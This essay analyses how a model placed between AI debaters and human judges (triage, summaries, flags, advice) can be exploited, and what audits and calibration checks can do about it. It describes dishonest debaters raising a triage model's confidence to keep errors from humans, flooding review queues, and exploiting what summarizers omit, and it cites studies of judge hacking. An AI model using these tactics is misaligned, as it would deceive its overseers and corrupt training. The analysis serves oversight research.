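# Attack surfaces in debate judging that combines humans and AI models

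## How debate works and where a model enters the judging

Debate is one proposed approach to scalable oversight, which the UK AI Security Institute describes as the problem of correctly rewarding AI behaviour that people cannot efficiently judge. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using the verdicts as the training reward, so that the systems learn to argue in whatever way wins.

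To save human time, a second model may process debates before they reach the human judge. It can choose which debates the human sees, shorten them, mark doubtful claims or recommend a verdict. A debater on the wrong side can then try to fool this model as well as the human.

### Two debaters and a weaker judge

Both debaters see the question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge names a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each benefits from exposing the other's mistakes.

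Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would choose Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. They go on until one side has nothing left that could change the judge's mind. The debaters follow a single branch of the tree of possible arguments, leaving out considerations such as Bali's beaches and Alaska's weather in February. If both play well, how that branch ends is evidence about the rest of the tree.

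Debate is designed in the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. In their version, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree. Many later experiments assign the sides, so one debater has to defend a wrong answer. "Dishonest debater" means the debater assigned the wrong answer, whatever it believes or intends.

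In theory the judge needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a form of debate that works by cross-examination. Alice writes out the result of every elementary step ("gate") in a long computation. Bob either accepts every result or points to one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs, and the judge checks only that gate. For a computation with *s* gates, the judge reads at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or 23 bits for about a million gates.

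### Consultancy, and two kinds of error

Researchers usually measure what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer unopposed. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this baseline and assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. This setup was meant to represent a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (training models on people's ratings), in which raters cannot tell true from false and so teach the model only to sound right. The judges answered questions about science fiction stories they had not read, relying on the debaters' arguments and quotations. With human debaters, they were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the difference disappeared.

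Debate did better in a newer test with AI debaters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known developments in science and technology, with members of the public as judges. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, while consultancy brought no gain (51.25% before, 48.75% after). The improvement from debate is real, but it began from a low start, and the judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time.

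A judge makes a false acceptance by accepting a wrong claim and a false rejection by rejecting a right one. When a debate sets two fixed answers against each other, every wrong verdict is both at once. The two errors can occur separately when the judge has to decide whether a single answer is correct. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this second setup on coding and logic problems, with one model proposing a solution and a critic agreeing or disagreeing. The critic helped in three of five model pairings, where it cut false acceptances by 7.3 to 10 percentage points and left false rejections roughly unchanged. They consider false acceptance the worse error in training, because it reinforces flawed reasoning, whereas a false rejection only withholds a reward the model had earned.

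### Average case and worst case

All these percentages are averages over the debaters the judges happened to face. A worst-case guarantee, the kind of result Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove, is much stronger because it means the right side can win against every strategy its opponent could use. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) formalizes the difference by measuring how far the outcome of a debate lies from the truth when the debaters play optimally. The debate promotes truth in the worst case if this distance never exceeds some bound ε, whatever the state of the world. It promotes truth in expectation if the average distance stays within ε.

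A small experiment in the 2018 paper shows why the difference matters. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were random, it identified 59.4% of the digits correctly, and its errors were more or less evenly spread. Then two debaters took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, and the true digit won on 88.9% of the images. The lies that still worked were concentrated on 8 and 9, with a 5 passing for an 8 or a 4 for a 9. This was probably because debaters could reveal only lit pixels, so an honest debater could not point to the dark spot where a real 8 would have had a stroke. Debate greatly improved the judge's average accuracy but left a weakness that a dishonest debater could reliably exploit.

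### Why put a model in between

Irving and colleagues already expected human time to run short, so they proposed training a model to predict human verdicts. The model would judge most debates alone, and people would judge some of the same debates to measure how closely it matched them.

Length is another reason. Michael and colleagues' sessions averaged about 1,000 words, which a person can read in a few minutes. Debates about serious work would be longer. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider AI research tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days, and they describe human judges reading "the debate, or some output from it". The 2018 paper raises the possibility of a debate a hundred statements long in which the human can follow only three at a time.

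People also tire and skim, even in short, paid studies. In a third of the mistakes that Michael and colleagues analysed, the judge had ended the session too early, after a single round or right after switching answers. Carro and colleagues told their debaters to keep each turn within 100 words to hold the reader's attention. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) made participants spend a minimum time on each of six turns. They still dropped 31 of 400 submissions because the participant failed a question about the story or read faster than 400 words a minute.

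Another, more hopeful reason is that people and models make different mistakes. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a working example from Google DeepMind that checked single sentences of AI-written text for factual accuracy. It involved no debaters and nobody trying to fool the system. The model was more accurate than the human raters overall, but less accurate than they were on sentences where its own confidence was low. The researchers therefore sent those sentences to people, along with evidence the model had found, and got better results than either people or the model achieved alone.

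### One debate, four jobs

Suppose a company works roughly as Buhl and colleagues imagine. A research agent runs unattended in a closed data centre and sends back a paper, and the company holds a debate on whether the paper contains untrue claims. It does contain one, because the large speed-up it reports comes from comparing a new method with a badly tuned old one. The debater who defends the paper is therefore the dishonest one, and the other debater attacks it. They exchange forty turns, and several thousand other debates finish in the same week.

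In the first stage, triage, a layer takes in all the finished debates, perhaps with its own verdict on each and its confidence in that verdict, and sorts them into those it settles alone and those it sends to a person. If it settles a debate for the defender, the human judge never sees the transcript and so cannot notice anything odd in it.

If the debate does reach a person, the layer may first condense it, for example from forty turns to a page of summary or excerpts. The human then doesn't see the omitted turns, the original wording of anything paraphrased or, often, who was answering what. If the critic brought up the badly tuned baseline only once, in turn 23, between two complaints about notation, the judge will learn of it only if the layer treats it as a main point.

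The flagging layer goes through the debate claim by claim and marks the claims that look doubtful, without removing any text. But a judge in a hurry will read the marked passages and skim the rest, and cannot tell whether an unmarked claim passed a check or was never checked.

When the layer gives advice, it takes in the debate and whatever else it looks up, then provides a verdict, a confidence score, an explanation or a body of evidence alongside the transcript. The judge mostly does not see how the advice was produced. For instance, Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checking model 50 times on each sentence. After discarding malformed answers, the system took the most common rating as its verdict and the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. A rater who sees only the rating and the score does not learn what the other runs produced. A judge who has read a recommendation also cannot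 go back to seeing the case as it would have looked without one.

One pipeline may do all four jobs. Errors then accumulate from one stage to the next, because a flag can't help with a debate that triage has already settled. The view is what the judge finally sees.

### What a dishonest debater can reach

The debaters write the text that the layer reads. A dishonest debater controls only its own turns. It cannot edit the layer's instructions, its opponent's turns or the human's screen, but it may have learned from many earlier rounds what the layer tends to let through.

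The debater can use this without saying anything false. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater limited to accurate claims still chooses which ones to present, how to frame them and in what order. In their model, the verdict can stay correct while the debater uses this freedom to convey other information to the judge. Once a layer selects and shortens the material, the debater could plausibly use the same freedom to affect the verdict itself, because framing and order can affect what the layer keeps.

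The existing defence is the opponent, who can object. In the cross-examination described above, the critic chooses the one gate that the judge will check, and wins by finding an error. A layer that takes over this choice gains nothing from finding an error, and an objection that it leaves out cannot help the honest side. The proof also assumes that the judge can consult the transcript directly, so it does not apply to a judge who sees only the layer's version.

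*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes how often a check passes a false claim from how often the human carries out the check incorrectly. A dishonest debater who manipulates the model layer can raise the first rate without changing the second, because the judge still checks carefully but is shown a view that no longer contains the error.

A debater can plan this kind of failure, using some idea of how the layer works to write text that gets past it. Training can produce the same text without a plan, because it rewards whatever gets past the layer and so makes it more common. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports this happening with a model as judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critic's texts grew longer until it won on almost every problem. Winning through a judge's systematic errors instead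 of by being right is called judge hacking. A monitor that looks for deceit in a debater's reasoning might catch the planned attack but would probably miss the unplanned one.

Other errors in the layer are unintended. In two of the five pairings Elasky and colleagues tested, the judge model checked the proposed answer much less often once a critic had spoken, and relayed the critic's disagreement as testimony. Reading a debate can also make a model worse at judging. Among the models Carro and colleagues used as judges, Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% correct, while GPT-5.2 rose from 84.85% to 90.4%.

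Errors like these matter more once debaters train against them. Random errors should average out over training, as Buhl and colleagues argue, but systematic ones do not. Voudouris warns in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can steer their arguments towards a judge's blind spots. The post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* therefore distinguishes the questions people normally receive from the induced distribution, which is the questions that reach the judge once debaters have learned to play well. Its argument concerns human judges but also applies to a layer. A layer that errs on 1% of ordinary debates could err on most of the debates it receives if training has taught debaters to produce debates like that 1%.

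Buhl and colleagues also allow for the worse possibility that a judge model deliberately misrepresents human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the system under training. Unless otherwise stated, the layer in the following sections is well-meaning but fallible. It favours neither side and colludes with no one, but a debater can still mislead it.

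## Triage: which debates reach a human

The company's human judges have time for a few hundred of the several thousand debates each week, and triage determines which ones they judge. Usually, the model settles a debate if its confidence in its verdict exceeds a threshold, and a person settles the rest. Researchers study such rules as selective prediction, in which a model may decline to answer, and as learning to defer, in which a system learns who should decide each case.

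The triage rule sends a debate to a human only when the model's confidence in its verdict is low, so it misses mistakes the model makes with high confidence. A dishonest debater gains most from those mistakes.

### What routing gains without an adversary

The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues measured the benefit of triage on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users, which trained raters had labelled accurate or inaccurate. The model alone matched the labels 87.7% of the time. Unassisted online workers reached 80.6%, based on the majority of about five ratings per sentence. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when the researchers kept the model's rating wherever its confidence exceeded 0.62 and used the human majority elsewhere. The human majority decided only 280 sentences, or 15%, and was right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the model.

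The model only ever chose between two ratings, so its confidence (the share of valid runs that agreed) lay between 0.5 and 1. For a typical sentence, about 33 of the 50 runs were valid. In that case, the sentence goes to a person if 20 runs agree (0.61) and stays with the model if 21 agree (0.64).

Routing helped partly because the model was fairly well calibrated. Its confidence was close to its actual rate of being right, so low confidence pointed to the sentences it was likely to get wrong. Routing also helped because people's mistakes were partly different from the model's. The study's totals imply that the model was right on about 92% of the sentences above the threshold and people on about 82%. Below the threshold, the model's accuracy was more than 30 points lower, and people's was only about 11 points lower.

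The effect of routing, compared with using the model alone, comes down to one line:

*change in error rate = share of cases sent to people × (people's error rate on those cases − the model's error rate on those cases)*

In the study this is 0.146 × (28.7% − 39.5%), or about −1.6 percentage points. Routing helps only if people do better than the model on the cases they receive, regardless of how either scores on other cases.

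The gain is real but small. The researchers chose the threshold using the same data they tested it on, though a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the model alone. In a later wave, with more practised raters, routing reached 90.3%. The sentences date from late 2023 and early 2024, and the fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. People would probably outperform a current model in fewer cases.

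### Hiding the model's mistakes

Nobody attacked that system, but its results can illustrate how much an attack could reduce accuracy. The model was wrong on about 111 of the 280 sentences it passed to humans. Suppose that each of these 111 were a debate in which the model favoured the dishonest debater, and that the debater pushed the model's confidence above 0.62 every time. Humans would then see only the other 169 cases, all of which the model already had right. If they still scored 71.3% on them, they would overturn about 49 correct verdicts and correct no errors. Accuracy over all 1,918 cases would fall to about 85.2%, which is worse than using the model alone.

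The 71.3% is an assumption, and people might well do better on the remaining cases. At 90%, overall accuracy would be 86.8%. But they could not beat the model alone, because the queue contains only debates the model judged correctly, and even a perfect human score would only match it.

On the same assumption, an attacker needs to hide only about 43 of the 111 cases to cancel the whole benefit of routing.

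| Scenario | Cases people judge | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 | 87.7% |
| Routing, no adversary | 280 | 89.3% |
| 43 of the model's mistakes hidden | 237 | 87.7% |
| All 111 hidden | 169 | 85.2% |
| Every case sent to people | 1,918 | 80.6% |

A debater may need to change only a few of the model's runs to keep a case from reaching a person. If 18 of 33 runs favour the defender in the company's debate about the badly tuned baseline, the case goes to a person. If one fluent paragraph on how the old method's settings were chosen shifts three more runs to the defender, the case no longer goes to a person. With 33 valid runs, changing at most four is enough to remove any case from the human queue.

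### How far text can move a model's confidence

The evidence that debaters could do this comes from related settings. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment, in which 14 models judged answers to questions about images on a scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", first without and then with an explanation supporting the answer. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation and 29.7% when they saw a plain justification.

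For triage, the size of individual shifts in a judge's verdicts matters more than the average shift. When wrong answers that a judge had called "definitely incorrect" came with a plausible explanation, the judge accepted 36% to 39% of them and called 23% "definitely correct". With empty filler instead of an explanation, the judge accepted 10% and called 7% "definitely correct". A rule that sends only hesitant verdicts to a person would have missed the 23%, because the judge was certain both before and after seeing the explanation.

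Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, because the judges also accepted more of the right answers. An operator watching that figure would hardly have noticed the effect. Arguments written with 41 persuasion techniques worked no better on average than ordinary justifications, so a debater could find this weakness by chance during training.

Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, became slightly better at rejecting wrong answers when they saw explanations, although Luna was misled on a second dataset. The explanations were also one-sided, whereas a debate has an opponent. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) offers some evidence that an opponent helps. When GPT-4o and the small model Qwen-2.5-7B judged claims about Covid and climate, they lost much of their accuracy if a lone consultant argued for the wrong side, but less if two debaters argued.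 A triage model that has read both sides should be harder to fool than Cai and colleagues' figures suggest, but nobody has measured how much harder.

*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack on a confidence threshold. The attack altered images slightly so that a model's confidence changed while its answer stayed identical, character for character. The threshold was set to let through 10% of wrong answers on unaltered images. Under attack, it let through up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously stopped. When the attack targeted the threshold's own confidence score, the system did worse than one that accepted every answer, in all 12 combinations of model and test. This is the measured counterpart of the 85.2% in the illustration.

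Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested an obvious remedy, a separate model that checks the answers, against attackers with increasing access to that checker. They measured how often it scored a right answer above a wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. The rate was 65.5% on clean images, 57.1% against an attack designed without access to the checker and 60.1% when attackers could see only its decisions. It fell to 48.0% when they could see its scores and 28.7% when they had full access. Debaters in training are in a similar position, since their rewards carry information about how the layer ruled. A reward based only on wins and losses reveals less than one based on the layer's confidence, which is a reason to keep the confidence score out of the reward. Even then, thousands of rounds of training could reveal a good deal.

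These attackers altered pixels and had full access to the answering model. Their main experiments left out confidence based on agreement between repeated runs, the kind Jain and colleagues used. *Forced Deferral* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) did include such a measure, the overlap in wording between five sampled answers. A specially designed border around the image reduced that overlap from 0.55 to 0.30 for one model. The attack aimed to lower confidence, so the result does not show that agreement is equally easy to raise. But repetition offers little protection in principle, because all 50 runs read the same debate and a misleading passage can sway them all in the same direction.

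### Attacking the router itself

Some systems use a separate small model for routing. Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, attacked cascades in which a cheap language model answers first and a small decision model determines whether to accept the answer or call a stronger model. In one set-up, text appended to the question reduced the cascade's accuracy from 78% to 21%. The stronger model, given the same attacked questions directly, still got 63% right. Most of the drop came from the decision model. Its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 18%, and it accepted wrong answers that the stronger model would often have corrected.

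Sun and colleagues also prove that a cascade does worse than its last stage alone if that stage is at least as accurate on every group of cases settled earlier, and more accurate on one of them. This result does not apply directly to human judges, because in the fact-checking study the model was better than people on most of what it settled. But how well a cascade does still depends on which judge receives which cases, so an attacker who controls the assignment can make a system of two competent judges worse than either.

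Filters for strange-looking text offered limited help. The strictest one stopped roughly 80% of the attacks but also flagged 45.5% of harmless inputs. A debater who writes ordinary prose would give such a filter even fewer signs to detect.

Training the router against attacks works better, but it makes the system somewhat less accurate in normal use. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) studied a router that assigns images to a model or to one of several simulated experts. Small changes to the images cut the system's accuracy from 72.8% to 17.2%. With a hardened router, accuracy was 67.0% on clean images and 49.8% under the same attack. When the attacker tried to send every image to the weakest expert, accuracy was 64.8% with the hardened router and 13.4% with the original. However, the method relies on a limit to how far the attacker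 can change each image, and no comparable limit applies to a debater who writes half the transcript.

Formal guarantees have the same difficulty. Selective prediction can come with a proof that errors among the accepted cases stay below a chosen rate, but the standard proofs assume that cases are drawn independently from one distribution, as *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) explains. Debaters who adapt to the layer break that assumption, because the layer then faces the induced distribution instead of the cases its operators used to set the threshold. Guarantees for model judges may also require disagreement with humans to fall as the judge's confidence rises. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) reports that this condition fails even without an attacker when the judge must choose among many candidates. A two-sided debate avoids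 that problem, but a debater who makes the judge confidently wrong still violates the condition.

*Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), a theoretical paper on inputs that an adversary chooses, describes the aim as making no mistakes while limiting how often the system abstains. One cautious rule in this literature is to answer only when every classifier consistent with past data agrees. In triage, each abstention sends another case to a human judge, and a debater may be able to exploit that too.

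### Flooding the human queue

A debater benefits when the layer is confident in its favor, but if the layer is about to rule against it, it has reason to create doubt so that the debate goes to a human, who may be tired or easier to persuade. An honest debater will legitimately do the same when the layer is mistaken. A fall in confidence therefore doesn't prove foul play, and a system that ignored it would take away the honest side's route of appeal.

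Lowering confidence on a large scale looks feasible. Liu, Zeng and colleagues attacked cascades whose thresholds normally pass only a small share of questions to the second stage, and the attack sent nearly all questions there. In their experiments that stage was a stronger model with no limit on its workload, so the answers improved. In one cascade designed to pass on 10% of questions, accuracy rose from 74.4% to 89.7%, and the operator bore the cost.

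Human judges have limited time. At the fact-checking study's pace of about 25 ratings an hour and 5.5 ratings per sentence, the 280 routed cases would take about 61 hours of work, and all 1,918 would take about 420. Even if people judged every case, accuracy would be only the 80.6% they reached on the full set.

If the company could not pay, someone could hide cases from human reviewers by flooding the queue, without raising the model's confidence in those cases. Suppose a flood adds 1,000 cases that the model judges correctly, while people still have time for 280. If they choose at random, each case has a 22% chance of reaching a person, and people see about 24 of the model's 111 mistakes.

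The judges could also hurry to get through everything. Mou and Wynn (2026) argue in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that most research on deferral does not allow for this, because it treats an expert's reliability as fixed when fatigue and bias make it vary. They propose a router that tracks the expert's recent results and adjusts what it sends, and it outperformed earlier methods on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection. But if an attacker tired the judges with a flood of debates, such a router would leave more cases with the model, which would help a debater whom the model already favours.

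Operators can at least look for signs of flooding. Sun and colleagues recommend watching for unusual rates of escalation. Operators can also check the layer's calibration. If it reports 55% confidence on a group of cases but is right on 95% of them, something has pushed its confidence down. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) proposes a test of this kind with a reference dataset, to catch institutions that deliberately make their own models look unsure about certain people. To work against debaters, the reference set would have to include recent debates, because older ones would not contain what debaters have learned since.

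### Random audits

The company could send people a random sample of the debates the layer has settled, regardless of the layer's confidence, because a debater can influence that confidence but not the random selection. The original debate proposal already included human checks on some of the model's cases. Used as a defence, such checks also give every hidden lie some chance of being discovered.

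How much auditing helps depends on what the company does when it discovers a wrong verdict. If people audit 2% of settled debates and recognise a wrong verdict 71.3% of the time, each wrong verdict has a 1.4% chance of being caught. Over 100 wrong verdicts, the chance of catching at least one is about 76%. That is useful if a single discovery is enough for the company to withdraw the debater or discard the training run.

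In ordinary training, each debate earns its own reward, so the relevant figure is the 1.4% chance of catching a lie. At that rate, lying stops being worthwhile only if the penalty for being caught is at least 69 times the gain from winning (0.986 divided by 0.014, using unrounded values). Auditing 10% of debates lowers that ratio to 13. If the penalty can't exceed the gain, people have to audit about 70% of the settled debates, so triage saves them very little work.

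The 71.3% behind these numbers is generous, because it is the accuracy of a majority vote on all the routed sentences, including those the model had right. On the sentences the model got wrong, single unassisted raters in the fact-checking study were right only 61.5% of the time, which raises the required penalty to about 80 times the gain. Debates written to mislead may be harder still. In the manipulated debates that Liu and colleagues staged, even the most confident human judges were right less than half the time. At a catch rate of 50%, the penalty has to be 99 times the gain, and the chance of catching at least one of 100 lies drops to 63%.

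Auditors also dispute correct verdicts. In the illustration with all 111 mistakes hidden, a 2% audit would cover about 30 right verdicts and 5 wrong ones. People who are right 71.3% of the time would object to about 9 of the right verdicts and 3 of the wrong ones, so most objections would be mistaken. If the company imposed a penalty of 69 times the gain on every winner whose verdict an auditor disputed, an honest winner would lose about 40% of its expected reward to mistaken penalties. A slower second review of each disputed case would avoid much of this, and it would be practical because a batch of this size would produce only a dozen or so disputes.

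Audits can also show that the layer's error rate has risen, without identifying any particular lie, but this takes time. Hiding the 111 mistakes raises the share of wrong verdicts among settled cases from 7.6% to 13.5%. In a sample of 35, that means about five wrong verdicts instead of about three, a difference that chance could easily produce. After 20 such batches, the expected count is 94 instead of 53, which would be hard to miss even if the auditors made some errors. By then the layer would have let through about 2,200 hidden mistakes and, in training, rewarded the dishonest debater for each one.

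## Summaries and excerpts: what the human reads of a debate

A debate that reaches a human is still long. At 100 words a turn, the forty turns about the badly tuned baseline come to 4,000 words, or about 20 minutes of reading at 200 words a minute. Reading 300 such debates a week would take 100 hours, so the company gives its judges a 400-word page on each debate, which cuts the reading to 10 hours.

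A summary can mislead without containing a false sentence. Suppose it reports that the defender explained how the paper measured the speed-up, and that the critic questioned the notation and some experimental choices. Both statements are accurate, but they give a judge no reason to suspect that the speed-up comes from the baseline.

### How a true summary changes the verdict

*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with financial documents. Language models condensed 300 sections of quarterly reports from large US companies to about 4% of their length, producing summaries that were fluent and factually plausible. Two other models then read either the original or the summary and rated the company's outlook as good, neutral or bad. When the prompt simply asked for a summary, the summary and the original received different ratings in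 31.5% of cases. Some of this was noise, since the same model rereading the same original gave a different rating 7% of the time. For transcripts of earnings calls, the ratings differed in 24.9% of cases, compared with 5.7% when a model reread the original.

The summaries left out much of the context needed to interpret the headline results, such as caveats and comparisons. Lee and colleagues split each report into single facts and found that context made up 25% of the facts in the reports but 9% of those in the summaries. When they added the missing context to summaries that had changed the rating, the original rating came back in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of boilerplate or random facts restored it in only 16% to 19%. Missing context therefore explains some of the changed ratings, but not all. In a debate, the critic's whole case may be a caveat, for example that the speed-up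 holds only against an old method nobody had tuned.

Summaries of science lose qualifications too. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. A typical change turned a result about the patients in one trial into a statement about patients in general. In summaries of medical articles, the odds of such a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for models as for expert human writers. Asking for accuracy often made broad conclusions more common. They appeared in 20% of the medical abstracts, in 46% of DeepSeek's summaries of those abstracts after a simple request, and in 87% after an instruction to avoid inaccuracies. The Claude models did best, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved slightly when asked for accuracy. These models date from early 2025 or before,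 so the exact rates are out of date.

A summarizer can also leave out a point because of its position in the text. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025), five models summarized European Parliament debates and systematically left out speeches from the middle. Telling them to give all speakers equal attention did not help. Summarizers also underrepresent points that few people make. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had models summarize 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, and every model represented minority opinions less well than the rest. The critic's remark about the baseline came only once, in turn 23 of 40, so it is at risk of omission for both reasons. Training would reward a dishonest debater for whatever keeps a damaging exchange short and surrounds it with other material.

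Emphasis depends on which model writes the summary. Lee and colleagues compared four summarizers on the same documents, and any two led to different ratings about a quarter of the time. Some summarizers moved the ratings up and others down. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) examined news summaries by 27 models and found that they were often more likely than human-written summaries to frame events through selective emphasis and omission. If a summarizer consistently leans in one direction, debaters can learn to exploit it.

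A summary may also repeat a debater's framing as if it were neutral description. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied this with abstracts of 30 cancer trials in which the treatment had no statistically significant effect on the main outcome. Each abstract had a version with "spin" that overstated the benefit and a version without it. In one pair, the treatment was "at least as effective" as the alternative in the spun version and "not more effective" in the neutral one. In an earlier study, medical experts had rated the treatments 0.71 points more beneficial, on a scale from 0 to 10, after reading the spun versions. The difference was larger for all 22 language models tested.

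The spin then carried over into plain-language summaries that the models wrote. Three models read these summaries and rated the treatments 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the source had been spun. One of the three, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did so even though it could tell spun from neutral abstracts 97% of the time when asked directly. The study tested models from 2024 and earlier, and models rather than people read the summaries. But the problem could be worse for a debate judge, because a claim that plainly comes from an interested party when it appears in the defender's own turn may look like an independent finding in a summary.

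*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that summaries often made slanted articles more neutral, though not evenly. On Israel and the Middle East, 45% of left-leaning articles became neutral, compared with 33% of right-leaning ones. On abortion, the figures were 29% and 36%. More neutral wording may be good for news readers, but a debate judge has to find out which side is right. If a summary turns "this comparison is invalid" into "the critic raised concerns about the comparison", it weakens the argument that should decide the case.

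Summaries influence people as well as models. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025), 2,004 people saw mock search results on disputed health topics. An AI summary moved their attitudes towards its position by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a modest effect for one short text. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, 2025) reports a shopping experiment in which people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. Neither experiment involved judging a debate, and the decisions mattered little to the participants.

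### How little a judge needs to read

Reading only a small part of a debate can be safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to decide a question correctly, whatever the dishonest debater writes. The count includes any bits of the original question that the judge looks up, but not the unread parts of the transcript, which can be enormous.

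Their method of cross-examination keeps this number low. A tiny computation shows how it works. Take four input bits, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and three gates:

- Gate 1 outputs 1 if at least one of the first two bits is 1.
- Gate 2 outputs 1 only if the last two bits are both 1.
- Gate 3 outputs 1 only if gates 1 and 2 both output 1.

The correct final output is 1, but Alice is arguing for 0. She has to write down a value for every gate, and she writes 1, 0, 0. Her value for gate 3 follows from the two before it, so the false step is gate 2, and Bob points to it. The judge looks up Alice's value for gate 2, which is 0, and its two inputs, which are both 1. Gate 2 should output 1, so Bob wins.

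If Alice's final output is wrong, she must leave an error for Bob to find, though she can choose where to put it. The output would be correct if every gate followed from its inputs and those inputs traced back to the real question. If her output is right and she writes everything out truthfully, Bob has no error to point to.

The judge reads at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits. The number of the gate Bob chose takes log₂ *s* bits, and Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs take one bit each. In the example, the total is five bits, more than the four input bits, so cross-examination saves the judge no reading. For a million gates, the total is only 23 bits.

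No method could do much better. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if the answer depends on all *n* bits of the question, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits. Even a judge who reads at random and may be wrong a third of the time must read at least log₂ *n* − 3 bits. A human judge would read sentences instead of bits, and one step of a real argument might fill a paragraph, but the judge's work grows very slowly as the argument gets longer.

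### Why it matters who chooses

The 23 bits are enough only because Bob chooses where the judge looks. Suppose a summarizer instead picks 100 of the million steps at random and the judge checks each one perfectly. If Alice has made a single false step, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being among the 100. The judge reads 300 bits, about 13 times as many as in cross-examination, and almost certainly misses the error. To have an even chance of catching it, the judge would need to check half a million steps.

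A real summarizer selects steps that seem important, so on ordinary debates it should do far better than the 1 in 10,000 chance from random selection. But it could do worse against a debater who has learned which kinds of step it reliably skips. Alice could put the error in one of those steps, where it would never be checked, whereas random selection would give it the same chance of a check as any other step.

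A summarizer also lacks Bob's incentive to find the error. Its developers probably trained it to write short, readable and accurate text, and a summary that leaves out the decisive step can be all three. The company could reward the summarizer for exposing errors, but that would in effect add another critic with its own incentive to exaggerate, and someone would have to check its complaints.

### What better summarizers can and cannot do

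Better summarizing methods reduce the damage. When Lee and colleagues told the summarizer to keep the caveats and comparisons needed to interpret each point, the share of changed ratings for quarterly reports fell from 31.5% to 21.2%. They also had two models write competing summaries, and an agent checked their disagreements against the source and chose the better-supported version. That lowered the share to 19.5%, still well above the 7% from rereading. The total computing cost rose from $6.69 for the plain summaries to $8.06 with the better instructions and $9.07 with the agent. Most of the benefit came from the better instructions, and the agent's small advantage over them was not statistically significant.

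Longer summaries helped less than one might expect. When Lee and colleagues raised the limit from 5 bullet points to 40, ratings still changed much more often than on rereading. Changing the procedure worked better for parliamentary debates. Cunningham and colleagues had the models summarize each speech separately, under headings such as issue, position, argument and proposal, then combine the results. With this method, the models neglected speeches from the middle significantly less. In the company's case, turn 23 would get its own summary before any decision about how much space to give it.

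A good summary can be more useful than the full text. Lee and colleagues tested their method in a commercial system that forecasts share prices. Their summaries cut the text by more than 90%, and the correlation between forecasts and later returns was 8.3% higher than with the full documents. Plain summaries made the forecasts worse. Human judges, who tire and skim, might benefit even more from summaries that leave out repetition and keep the main dispute clear.

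None of this brings the summarizer under the theorem, because these results are averages over documents that nobody wrote to fool a summarizer.

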